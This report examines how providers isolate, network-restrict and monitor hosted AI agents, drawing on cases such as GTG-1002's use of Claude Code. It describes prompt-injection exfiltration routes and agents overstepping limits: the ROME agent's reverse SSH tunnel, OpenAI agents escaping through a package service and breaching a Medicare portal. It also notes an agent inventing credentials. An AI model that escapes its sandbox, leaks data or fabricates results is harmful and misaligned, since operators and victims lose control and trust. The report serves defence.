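Microsoft's VS Code includes a tunnel that lets developers work on a remote computer. *The Accidental C2* (Chester, 2026) shows that the tunnel can also run commands and move files, which is most of what an intruder needs to control a hacked machine.

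In December 2024, the security companies SentinelOne and Tinexta Cyber described attacks that summer on large IT service companies in southern Europe, which they attributed to a group probably linked to China. The attackers used VS Code's tunnel to control machines they had broken into. Because the program carried Microsoft's signature and connected to Microsoft's servers, its activity looked much like normal development work. The published account describes human operators, not AI agents. Tunnels are a worse problem on agent machines because an agent may need one for its job.

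### GTG-1002

The clearest case of an agent carrying out an attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

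The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to common hacking tools through MCP. They told Claude that it worked for a security company and was carrying out authorised tests, and they split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. The agent searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The agent also made things up, for instance claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

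This is Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product. The company didn't publish the addresses or files that would let outsiders look for the same intruders, and some security researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign really was. The case also doesn't show that the campaign depended on easy server rental, because a state-backed group can get servers under almost any rules. The group needed Anthropic for access to the model.

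Ordinary criminals have used agents in a similar way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one extortionist had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations to break in, choose which data to steal and draft ransom demands.

### Borrowed reputation and blocked neighbours

Email and web filters rate a link partly by its domain. A page on a popular site builder benefits from the domain's years of legitimate use, whereas a newly registered domain looks suspicious. The builder also supplies the encryption certificate that browsers expect. A company that blocked the whole domain would lose access to every honest site on it, so a criminal's page is likely to stay reachable until somebody reports it.

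Many businesses have to accept traffic from the big cloud providers' address ranges because their suppliers' systems run there. An attacker who rents a machine from one of those providers gets an address that the victim may hesitate to block.

Blocking a range of addresses harms honest customers. From February 2025, Spanish internet providers blocked some of Cloudflare's addresses during football matches, under a court order that the league LaLiga had obtained against pirate streams. Thousands of sites can share one of these addresses, so unrelated businesses went offline too. A block against phishing or attack traffic would do the same damage. An agent's operator may also inherit an address that mail servers already reject because of a previous tenant.

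### Should providers check who their customers are?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and certify their procedures to the department every year. The rule would also have covered foreign resellers of American services. Its definition of a cloud service included free trials, so Cloudflare might have had to check customers' identities before providing something like its temporary accounts. Providers with an approved programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption. A separate part of the rule would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

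The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reports, and none appears to have followed. The identity checks rest mainly on a January 2021 order that the revocation left in place, so the department could still finalise them, but a proposal does not bind providers.

The case for identity checks is strongest against large-scale abuse. PurpleUrchin needed thousands of new accounts, and a verified document for each would have cost far more than a new email address. Checks could also let a provider refuse customers it had already banned, and would give the police a name to start from. Qu and colleagues recommend a related approach for agents: adding friction to fully automated purchases, watching for unusual patterns of machine rental and asking for human verification in sensitive cases. They concede that central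 controls would make self-funding agents rarer but would not eliminate them.

The main objection to identity checks is that criminals can evade them. They can buy stolen identity documents, pay somebody to open an account, take over an honest customer's verified account, or use a provider in a country that doesn't require these checks. The groups with the most resources, such as GTG-1002, would probably find this easiest, so checks would do more against cheap mass abuse than against espionage.

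**Cost** matters because the rentals are so cheap. If checking a document costs $1.50, that adds 15% to the price of VpsAgent's cheapest 30-day server and is three times the price of its cheapest short rental. Small providers would struggle more than large ones because they would have fewer customers to cover the cost of secure storage, trained staff and annual paperwork. A rule limited to foreign customers doesn't avoid this, because a provider has to check everyone to some extent to find out who is foreign.

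**Privacy** also matters to honest customers. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons to rent a server without giving their name, and a provider that collects identity documents becomes a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected largely to check ages.

One proposed compromise would let people prove that a real person is involved without giving their name. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a user, for example from past purchases, issues a token. The user's agent presents it to another site, which learns that somebody has vouched for the user but not who the user is. If hosting providers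 accepted these tokens, they would make mass sign-ups harder without storing copies of customers' passports. But the tokens wouldn't help the police identify a customer, and criminals might buy them from real users, as they already buy accounts.

A provider can also ask for less proof of identity for machines that can do less harm. An hour-long preview with no shell is far less useful to a criminal than a month on a GPU server with unrestricted outbound traffic, so it is reasonable to offer the preview anonymously but require a verified name for the server. The sellers that rent out full servers for an anonymous stablecoin payment have dropped the identity check where it would be most useful.

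## How do providers keep an agent's code away from the host and other customers?

A hosting provider has to treat an agent's code as potentially hostile even if it trusts the customer, because an honest operator's agent can still install a malicious package or follow an injected instruction. The same physical server usually runs machines for many other customers, so the provider needs a boundary that holds even when an intruder controls everything inside it.

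Containers isolate an agent's code weakly because all containers on a host share one kernel. A program must make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open a file, start a process or send network traffic. The same kernel enforces the namespaces that keep containers apart, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in it can reach the host and all its other containers. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* adds that the software that runs containers often has a privileged account on the host and access to most of the host kernel's system calls.

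### Methods that share the host's kernel

The lightest method runs the program directly on the host and restricts what the kernel lets it do. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that does this for agents without administrator rights. It combines two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock limits the files a process can use and the ports it can connect to. Seccomp blocks certain system calls and pauses others while a supervising program checks them, for instance by comparing a connection's destination with an allowlist.

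Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds (ms), roughly 5 ms more than without Sandlock. Docker took about 260 ms, 44 times as long as Sandlock. An agent that started a new sandbox for each of 30 commands would wait about 8 seconds with Docker and about 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. Hosted agents gain less from the faster startup, because they usually start a machine once and then send it many commands.

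Python, Node and other common programming tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed all ten of the researchers' checks, such as whether it blocked a program from reading a forbidden file. The checks didn't include attacks on the kernel, which Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to withstand. They recommend microVMs for servers that hostile customers share, even though Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

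A container can run almost any Linux software because the software still uses a real Linux kernel. Code can escape the container only through a flaw in the kernel or the container software, or through a careless setting like those Pasquini and colleagues found in security-testing agents.

### Methods that add another kernel

gVisor puts a second kernel, called Sentry, between the program and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. According to gVisor, a slightly more privileged helper called Gofer takes care of requests that Sentry can't serve. An intruder would normally have to break through Sentry first and then find another flaw in the host's kernel or in Gofer.

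gVisor's Sentry implements only a subset of Linux's system calls, so some software may fail, according to *Sandboxing*, the hosting company bunny.net's guide to its use of gVisor. Wang and Zheng write that tools for building software can also run more slowly. Agents can still run in gVisor. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran OpenClaw and two other agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with the models and chat server the agents used.

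A **microVM** uses the processor's virtualisation features to give each workload its own Linux kernel. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, built the best-known microVM software, Firecracker, for short jobs. It provides only the few simulated devices that a basic Linux system needs, which leaves an intruder less code to attack. E2B writes that an intruder who exploits the kernel inside one of its machines would still need to escape from Firecracker to reach the host. Firecracker depends on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, so an intruder can still reach some of that kernel, but much less than from a container.

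MicroVMs can run most Linux software, including containers, but a provider may add restrictions. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) reports that, at its launch in June, AWS's new microVM service supported only ARM processors and blocked a type of outbound traffic that containers need to look up domain names.

A full virtual machine also has its own kernel, but it simulates a more complete computer and can run other operating systems, such as Windows. To escape, an intruder needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The extra simulated devices add places to look for one. Researchers have demonstrated such escapes, including one from Oracle's VirtualBox listed in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025).

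An operator who rents an ordinary cloud server for OpenClaw usually gets a full virtual machine, which protects the provider and other customers from the agent. It doesn't protect the operator's own files on that server, which need another sandbox inside the machine.

### Isolates

A language isolate gives the program no operating system. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can run many isolates inside one process, each with its own memory. Cloudflare uses them for small programs that agents write. VentureBeat's *Cloudflare's new Dynamic Workers ditch containers to run AI agent code 100x* reports that a new isolate often runs on the same machine as the program that created it, and even in the same thread.

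Isolates therefore share more than any other method here, and a flaw in V8 could let one isolate read or change another's data. Cloudflare also discusses Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program infer secrets in memory from tiny timing differences. Isolates also can't run arbitrary Linux software. Carey and Carroll assign them jobs such as editing files, processing data or managing a code repository, and use a container for anything that needs Linux or a program compiled for Linux.

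### What each method costs

*Agent Runtime Isolation*, a personal blog post, compares start-up times and memory use using figures from other sources. The table lists them beside figures from Wang and Zheng, who measured only the Sandlock and Docker results on their own computer.

| Method | Start-up, Wang and Zheng | Start-up, *Agent Runtime Isolation* | Extra memory, *Agent Runtime Isolation* |
|---|---|---|---|
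| Restricted process (Sandlock) | 6 ms, measured | – | – |
| Docker container | About 260 ms, measured | 10–50 ms | 10 MB |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 100 ms | 20 MB |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 125 ms | 5 MB |
| V8 isolate | – | Under 1 ms | 1 MB |

The higher figure for Docker is at least five times the lower one. The lower figure probably covers only runc, the component that starts the container's process, and not Docker's preparation of files and networking. A microVM must use more memory than the 5 MB given for Firecracker, because the kernel and programs inside it need memory too.

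Firecracker's 125 ms start time matches the best case in E2B's *Firecracker vs QEMU*, so it may not be typical. Full virtual machines are slower. Oxide (2026), which sells servers for running them, writes that they take seconds to start and occupy gigabytes, compared with milliseconds and megabytes for containers. On Oxide's own system, a new machine can take tens of seconds or even minutes to begin work.

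Based on these figures, start-up time no longer seems a strong reason to choose a container over a microVM for an agent that works for several minutes. It still matters for a calculation that lasts a fraction of a second, and Cloudflare uses this argument for isolates.

### What the main agent hosts use

Most of the large agent hosts describe some form of virtual machine:

| Host | Separation between customers | Source |
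|---|---|---|
| E2B | A Firecracker microVM for each session | E2B |
| Vercel | A Firecracker microVM for each sandbox | Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | A Firecracker microVM | AWS |
| Fly.io | Firecracker microVMs | E2B |
| Cloudflare | A virtual machine for each container; isolates for light jobs | Cloudflare's *Security model* |
| Modal | gVisor or virtual machines | Modal's *Best microVM sandboxes AI code execution* |
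| Daytona | Containers, and apparently microVMs as well | Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel* |

Cloudflare states that each of its sandboxes runs in its own virtual machine. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) describes them as relying on container-based isolation, which suggests a shared kernel, but Cloudflare is the better source on its own design.

Daytona's isolation method is the least certain. In February 2026, Emeni wrote in *Daytona vs E2B in 2026* that Daytona's containers shared a kernel, but the article appeared on the blog of Northflank, a competitor. By October, Prasakis listed both shared-kernel and microVM isolation for Daytona. The company moved its code to private repositories in June, so outsiders can no longer easily check.

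The table shows the designs but not how well each company has built them. Vercel claims in its documentation that the microVM boundary prevents escapes, but in August Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break out of a sandbox or defeat its network controls. It had already directed an open-weight model without safeguards to try. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the kernel inside the sandbox and wrote a program to search for flaws. Vercel promised to publish the contest's results but doesn't appear to have done so yet.

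### Isolation on a personal computer

People who run agents on their own computers have to arrange isolation themselves, and many don't. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of programming agents and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. The respondents came from the author's professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and a third worked in security, so the share among ordinary users may well be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking, setup and sharing files.

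Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove these obstacles. It shares the user's current folder with the microVM and automatically makes any port the agent opens available to programs on the Mac, but not to other machines. These conveniences also let a hostile agent delete the folder's contents or offer a malicious service through a port.

SideKernel and Docker's competing product each passed 19 of 23 tests, while the other three sandboxes each passed 12. But Prasakis designed and ran the tests, which measured convenient features rather than resistance to attack.

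### Disposable and persistent machines

A disposable machine exists for one task or session, after which the provider deletes it and everything on it, including any malware or forgotten servers. The two endless scripts that the agent Ash started for a stranger would have ended with its session on such a machine. But deleting the machine doesn't retrieve a password that has already been copied off it.

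A virtual machine, unlike a container, keeps running after its main program ends, so somebody has to make sure it is deleted. In Oxide's published example, a controlling machine creates a new virtual machine for each session of Claude Code. The virtual machine switches itself off when the agent finishes, and a separate program regularly deletes stopped machines and their disks. An agent that gets stuck never triggers this clean-up, so a time limit is also useful. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* recommends setting one, up to eight hours, and turning off the option to resume a suspended machine.

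Persistent machines suit longer work. A programming agent can return to a half-finished project without reinstalling its tools, and an assistant like OpenClaw needs its notes and schedule from one day to the next. An intruder benefits from the same continuity, to a degree that depends on what the provider saves:

| What survives a pause | Example | What an intruder could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Vercel's default | Planted files, but something has to start them again |
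| Files and memory | E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*; suspended machines in AWS's *Amazon Lambda MicroVMs* | Planted files and running programs |
| The machine never pauses | An ordinary rented server | Planted files, running programs and uninterrupted access |

Vercel stops a sandbox after five minutes by default, saves its files and restores them when the customer next sends a command. Stopping the sandbox ends any program an intruder is running, but any changes the intruder made to the files are restored too. If the intruder has altered the project's test script, the agent will run the altered script when it next tests its work.

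Snapshots can also carry an intruder's program or private data into other machines. E2B lets customers start many machines from one snapshot, so if an intruder's program was running when the customer took the snapshot, every new machine would start with that program running. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* warns that restoring a snapshot also restores any access tokens left in its files. If a developer reuses one person's snapshot for someone else, the second person gets the first person's files, even if the isolation between machines has no flaw.

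A compromise is to save only the finished work and rebuild the rest from a clean image each time. Sandlock can do a version of this for single commands by holding an agent's file changes separately until the operator keeps or discards them. However, the operator has to recognise unwanted changes to discard them, which is difficult when an agent has edited hundreds of files.

### Harm without an escape

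Every method so far controls what code can reach on the server where it runs. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that code with internet access and a valid key can upload private files, attack other computers or use the key without breaking out of its microVM. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells network controls with its sandboxes, but the cases from 2026 support the argument. OpenAI's agents got out through a package service that their machines were allowed to contact.

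In an everyday example from Cloudflare, an agent copies a private code project from a web address in which a developer's program has put an access token. Git, which makes the copy, saves that address in a settings file. The agent then installs the project's dependencies and runs its tests. Any of that outside code can read the token and, if the sandbox has internet access, send it out.

Every process in a Cloudflare sandbox has the same powers as the administrator, so running the tests under a separate Linux account wouldn't help. Cloudflare therefore treats the whole sandbox as the smallest unit of trust and advises using a separate one for each user or job. It also recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox so that the agent can't copy them, although the agent may still be able to misuse the services they give access to.

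A sandbox's output can also harm the people who view it. If a company shows an agent's draft web page under its own domain, hostile code in the page runs in the visitor's browser and can use the visitor's login to the company's site. Cloudflare recommends a separate domain for such previews. Shared folders can also let hostile code out of the sandbox, and Docker's *Isolation layers* lists workspace isolation and the hypervisor among the five layers that protect the host.

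Isolation also doesn't make a model better at recognising hostile instructions. Pirch and colleagues found four agents that mixed trusted and untrusted text, and one of them was NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. An attacker who injected an instruction could therefore use whatever powers the sandbox allowed the agent.

Splitting a task between several sandboxes can limit those powers. Wang and Zheng suggest running the stage that reads untrusted text without network access, and giving network access to another stage that never receives that text. An instruction hidden in a web page could then take over the first stage but could not send anything out directly. It could still distort the results that the first stage passes on. The developer also has to divide the task so that each stage can still do its job.

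## How do providers control what enters and leaves an agent's machine?

A provider can restrict which outside computers connect to an agent's machine and which ones the machine contacts. Inbound traffic is easier to control because most agents don't need strangers to connect to them.

### Who can connect to the machine

Microsoft accepts no inbound connections on the Windows computers it rents out for agents. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) explains that the operator's device and the cloud PC each open an outbound connection to Microsoft's cloud, which links the two. Neither end needs a program that waits for connections, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Network Flows*, so an internet-wide scan finds nothing to connect to. Microsoft's *Understanding Windows 365 Connectivity Requirements* adds that cloud PCs on the recommended network can't send traffic to one another. An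 intruder on one cloud PC therefore can't attack the others directly.

This works much like a reverse tunnel, except that users have to log in through Microsoft's identity service, so an attacker would need a working login instead of an open port. The operator depends on Microsoft's relay for every connection, and the machine is poorly suited to hosting a public website.

Akamai's recipe for OpenClaw limits incoming connections to SSH from the operator's own IP address, which keeps strangers away from both the control page and the SSH login. The main drawback is that home internet addresses often change, and the operator then has to update the rule before logging in. An operator who keeps getting locked out may be tempted to open SSH to every address, which Akamai tells its customers not to do.

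A login on the preview address lets several colleagues view a draft from anywhere and keeps out strangers who find a leaked link, but each viewer needs an account or a token. E2B's private addresses require a token, which a program can easily add to its requests but an ordinary browser doesn't add when someone clicks a link. Token protection therefore works better for automated tests than for demonstrations.

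An allowlist of source addresses still protects the machine if both the link and the password leak, as they did in the Manus demonstration. It fails if the permitted addresses change or if other people share them. Companies face this problem when they want a vendor's agents to reach an internal system. Cursor's *Security & Network* lists the addresses its cloud agents use, but advises against relying on them as the main protection because they change from time to time. Other customers' agents presumably use the same addresses. For code repositories, Cursor offers a proxy with three stable addresses.

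### Allowing destinations by name

Outbound traffic is harder to control because an agent usually needs some of it. The safest starting point is to block all outbound traffic, then allow only the destinations the task requires. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes an attacker already controls the agent's choices, so every protection has to work without relying on the model.

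In this design, the agent can contact only the model service, a proxy that checks the agent's requests to use tools, and the cluster's DNS service, which looks up the IP address behind a domain name. The agent has no direct route to the interface that controls the cluster. Any code it writes runs in a separate sandbox, normally with no outside connections. The design is untested, and Podala Narasimha reports no figures for how many attacks it would stop or how much it would slow an agent.

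The rule for the model service uses a domain name because IP addresses can change and be shared. Suppose an operator permits only the service's current address, 203.0.113.10. If the service moves to another address the next week, the agent stops working. If another customer then rents the old address, the agent can connect to that customer's server. The rule may also permit too much from the start, because thousands of websites can share one address.

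Firewalls can apply a name-based rule in different ways. Cilium, the networking software in Podala Narasimha's example, monitors the agent's DNS lookups and allows the addresses returned for approved names. This keeps the list of allowed addresses current, but other sites at those addresses may also be reachable. Vercel checks the name that a program gives at the start of an encrypted connection, and rejects the connection before any data passes if the name isn't approved. This can distinguish sites that share an address, but it depends on the program giving the true name.

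Support for name-based rules varies among cloud companies. According to Podala Narasimha, the built-in network rules in Amazon's Kubernetes service can't use names, so customers must add Cilium or a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for the feature and warns that it may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second for each pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name, which could be too few for a very large service.

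DNS lookups can themselves leak data. A program can put a stolen password into a name under an attacker's domain and look up that name, and the lookup normally reaches the attacker's DNS server. Podala Narasimha's example rule lets the agent look up any name. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, when a customer turns off general internet access, a sandbox can send lookups only to Cloudflare's own DNS servers. This protection is partial, because those servers would also have to refuse unapproved names to prevent the leak completely.

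### Reading the requests

A firewall that checks only names can't tell a download from an upload to the same site, because encryption hides the rest of the request. An inspecting proxy can, but it first has to decrypt the traffic. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how this works in the company's sandboxes:

1. Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which can vouch for the identity of websites, and sets the sandbox to trust it. The authority's secret key stays outside the sandbox.
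2. When a program in the sandbox tries to connect to a website, the proxy answers in the website's place, with a certificate from that authority.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and runs the customer's rules, which can refuse, change or log it.
4. If the rules permit the request, the proxy sends it to the real website over a second encrypted connection.

The proxy runs on the same physical server as the sandbox. Cloudflare describes the added delay as extremely small but gives no measurements.

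One of Cloudflare's examples permits only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and blocks requests that would upload or change something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar setting for Codex, the company's programming agent. This restriction makes uploads harder but doesn't prevent leaks, because a GET request can carry data in the web address. Manus sent its password to Rehberger this way.

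A proxy also can control only the traffic that passes through it. Cloudflare's handles web traffic only on ports 80 and 443, and traffic on other ports bypasses its rules unless the customer turns off general internet access. A customer who writes careful rules for web requests but leaves general access on could therefore miss a reverse SSH tunnel like the one in the ROME report. Docker's *Policies* describes a stricter design for sandboxes on a user's own computer, in which the proxy handles all web traffic and SSH needs a separate rule for each destination.

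GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in GitHub's data centres, has a firewall that covers only the programs the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

Inspection also creates problems for honest operators. The proxy can read everything the agent sends, including private code, so the operator has to trust whoever runs the proxy. Some programs don't work properly behind a proxy. For example, Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble downloading packages in Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*.

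### Keeping credentials off the machine

A proxy that can change requests can also add credentials to them. The usual alternative is to put a key in a settings file on the machine, where any program the agent runs can copy it. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage of a theft, but Cloudflare points out that many services don't support them.

With a credential-adding proxy, the agent sends a request without a key. The proxy adds the right key for the destination and forwards the request. Hostile code on the machine can't copy the key, because the key never reaches the machine. The operator can also replace the key in one place and give each sandbox a different one.

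Anthropic uses two proxies of this kind for Claude Code's cloud sessions. One adds keys that customers have stored for particular websites. The other, for GitHub, gives the machine a limited credential and swaps it for the customer's real one when a request goes out. It allows requests to GitHub's programming interface only for repositories (code projects) that the customer has attached to the session, and it blocks the deletion of branches, the parallel versions of a project. A script that needs the real GitHub token gets only a placeholder and may fail. Customers can avoid this by supplying their own token, but that token then reaches the machine unprotected.

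Cursor offers weaker protection for secrets. Customers can mark a secret as "Redacted", which hides it from the model and blocks code changes that contain it. But the secret still seems to be on the machine, so a hostile program could probably read it.

An agent can misuse a key without seeing it. If an injected instruction produces a request that fits the rules, the proxy adds the key just as it would for the operator. The rules therefore need to check what a request would do as well as where it goes. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can restart a program in a live system only if a person approves, and it can never reduce the program's running copies to zero. Kubernetes separately enforces the ban on zero copies, so an intruder with a stolen token can't avoid the ban by bypassing the proxy.

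In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent can reach most websites for which the customer has stored a key, even if the network setting would block them. An operator who wants to cut a session off from the internet therefore has to check the stored keys as well as the network setting.

Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends a stricter version for the small programs that Cloudflare runs in isolates. The customer blocks all internet access and gives the program direct links to specific services, such as one database. Cloudflare calls this the most secure design. It works well when the developer knows in advance which services a program needs, but a shell that has to run ordinary Linux software needs more than these links.

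### A coding agent with three destinations

Suppose an agent maintains the code of an online shop. It needs a model service, a public registry of JavaScript packages and one private repository on GitHub. The operator could set these rules:

1. Refuse all inbound connections.
2. Refuse all outbound connections, on every port, except those below.
3. Allow requests to the model service. The proxy adds the operator's key and discards any key that the machine sends.
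4. Allow downloads from the package registry, but no uploads.
5. Allow requests to the shop's repository, but to nothing else on GitHub. The proxy adds a token that works only for that repository and discards any other.
6. Answer DNS lookups only for these three services.

The repository rule has to check the full web address, because every project on GitHub shares the same domain. GitHub's firewall for Copilot lets customers allow a single path. The operator can't limit the repository to GET requests, though, because Git, the program that copies and updates code, uses other types of request even when it only downloads.

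When the agent finishes a repair, it sends the new code to the shop's repository. The proxy accepts the connection, checks that the address matches the repository rule, adds the token and forwards the request. GitHub accepts the code, and the agent gets confirmation of the upload but never sees the token.

A proxy can stop a variation on an attack that OpenAI warns about. The operator asks the agent to fix a bug and includes an email from a customer. The email contains a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually sends the latest code change to an outside website. When the agent runs the command, the proxy doesn't find the website on its list of allowed sites and returns an error, so the code stays on the machine.

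The rules don't make the permitted destinations safe. The attacker could use the same email to tell the agent to copy passwords into the shop's repository. The repository is private, so only people with access to it would see them, but the attacker could read them if it were public. If the operator had permitted all of GitHub and let the machine use its own tokens, the attacker could also put a token for their own repository in the email and have the agent upload the shop's code there.

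The model service receives much of what the agent reads because the model needs it to work. Podala Narasimha lists this as a risk that network rules can't remove. The rule about replacing keys prevents a different leak, in which hostile code uses the attacker's key to send the shop's data to the attacker's account at the same model company.

The package registry can deliver hostile software. Many packages run a program during installation, and a hostile one would have the same access to files as the agent. The rules would stop it from sending those files directly to its author. But it could alter the shop's code, which the agent would then upload and the company might install on its public servers, where these rules don't apply. A private registry that holds only reviewed packages reduces this risk, but someone has to review them. The registry itself can also have flaws, as did the package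 service that OpenAI's agents exploited.

Ready-made allowlists are usually much wider than this example. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list for Codex has 71 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Anthropic's default list for Claude Code includes every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. Cursor warns its customers against even a narrower entry that covers Amazon's storage in a single region, because an attacker could get an agent to send data to any Amazon customer's storage there. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security company PromptArmor, says researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through OpenAI's list that still work.

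### What the main services permit by default

The table shows what an agent can contact if the customer changes nothing.

| Service | Outbound internet access by default |
|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Full access during setup, then none once the agent starts |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and other sites on Anthropic's list |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a recommended list of sites for downloading software |
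| Cursor cloud agents | Full access |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Full access |
| E2B | Full access |
| Vercel Sandbox | Full access |
| UCloud sandboxes | Full access |

The entry for Cursor dates from April 2026 and those for Copilot, Cloudflare and E2B from August, so any of these defaults may have changed since. The information on E2B and the Chinese hosting company UCloud comes from E2B's *Internet access* and UCloud's *Network and Internet Access*.

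Three of the four ready-made programming agents restrict outbound access by default, while none of the four general sandbox services does. One likely reason is that an agent vendor knows roughly what its agent will do, whereas a sandbox company's customers run all kinds of programs. A sandbox that can't download anything would also look broken to a new customer. All four sandbox services let customers restrict outbound access, but the restrictions apply only if the customer turns them on.

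Providers also differ in their defaults for inbound traffic. E2B gives full outbound access but now keeps new projects' ports private. UCloud can publish services at public addresses by default. Tensorlake's *Networking* describes a web address for every running sandbox. Windows 365 for Agents accepts no inbound connections. Operators have to check inbound and outbound access separately, because a service that protects its ports may still let an agent send data anywhere.

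The protection a default gives also depends on who can change it. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set one Copilot firewall policy for a whole organisation, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Unless they do, each project's administrators can switch the firewall off. At Cursor, a user's setting overrides the team's unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the team's setting.

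### What an agent loses without a network

Cutting an agent off from the network completely would prevent most of these leaks, but it would also stop much of the work that people rent the machine for. *Trusted Network Mode*, the documentation for Moltis, a program that runs agents in containers, calls full isolation the safest option but notes that it breaks any task that needs to install packages, fetch data or call an outside service. Claude Code's cloud sessions also can't install packages if the customer turns off network access.

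Even a short allowlist takes effort to maintain. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take some trial and error, because one package can download its parts from several sites. Each site missing from the list interrupts the agent, and a frustrated operator may allow all sites.

Some services reduce the conflict by opening the network only while they prepare the machine. Codex does this by default. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives a similar example. A developer's program permits GitHub and a package registry, installs the software and then blocks all web requests without restarting the sandbox. This prevents an injected instruction that the agent reads later from using the earlier access, but a hostile package can still use it because its installation program runs while the network is open. The agent also can't install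 anything it finds it needs partway through the job.

According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI uses a managed list to control network access in its own work with Codex. The list allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The agent reads web pages from OpenAI's stored copies. This probably makes it harder to leak data through a web address, because the agent doesn't contact the live site.

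An allowlist doesn't suit an agent that researches a topic on the open web, because nobody can name the useful sites in advance. Willison popularised the principle that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Podala Narasimha's design draws on this principle. A research agent can have access to the open web if its machine holds no private files or credentials. An agent that works on private code needs the short allowlist, and an operator who wants both kinds of work can use separate machines for them.

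## How is abuse noticed and stopped, and who answers for the damage?

Even strict network rules let some harmful traffic through, so hosting providers also look for signs of abuse. They can do much of this without opening a customer's files, because a machine's traffic crosses their network and its programs run on their processors.

### What a provider can see

A provider's network equipment can keep a flow record of each connection, listing the addresses, ports, times and number of bytes but none of the content. If a machine uses the provider's DNS servers, the provider can also see which domain names it looks up. The software that divides the physical server among customers measures how much processor time each one uses.

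| What the provider sees | What it may mean | What an honest agent might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Processors or GPUs near full load for days | Mining | Training a model |
| A lasting connection to a mining pool | Mining | Very little that is legitimate |
| Failed connections to thousands of addresses on one port | A search for targets | An authorised security test |
| A large upload to an unfamiliar address | Theft of data | A backup |
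| Hundreds of requests to one website in a minute | A flood, or mass copying | Testing the operator's own site |

The most specific of these signs is contact with a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their computing power and share the coins, but a miner can hide the connection behind a private relay. Firewall alerts about suspicious traffic also revealed the ROME agent. Google offers some cloud customers a scan that searches a virtual machine's memory from outside for known mining programs.

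A break-in can be much harder to spot. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent, without an account or password, had made the server run instructions sent through its public interface. In a flow record, those requests would probably look like visits to a website.

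Providers therefore also depend on complaints. A victim can look up the attacking address in a public register to find which company owns it, then write to that company's abuse contact. If several customers share the address, the provider also needs the exact time, and often the source port, to identify the machine that sent the traffic.

But victims can't complain about abuse they haven't noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

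The company that runs an agent has better evidence than the host, because it can record the agent's commands and reasoning. Reading those records is expensive in large volumes. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with AI models running on around 7,000 GPUs.

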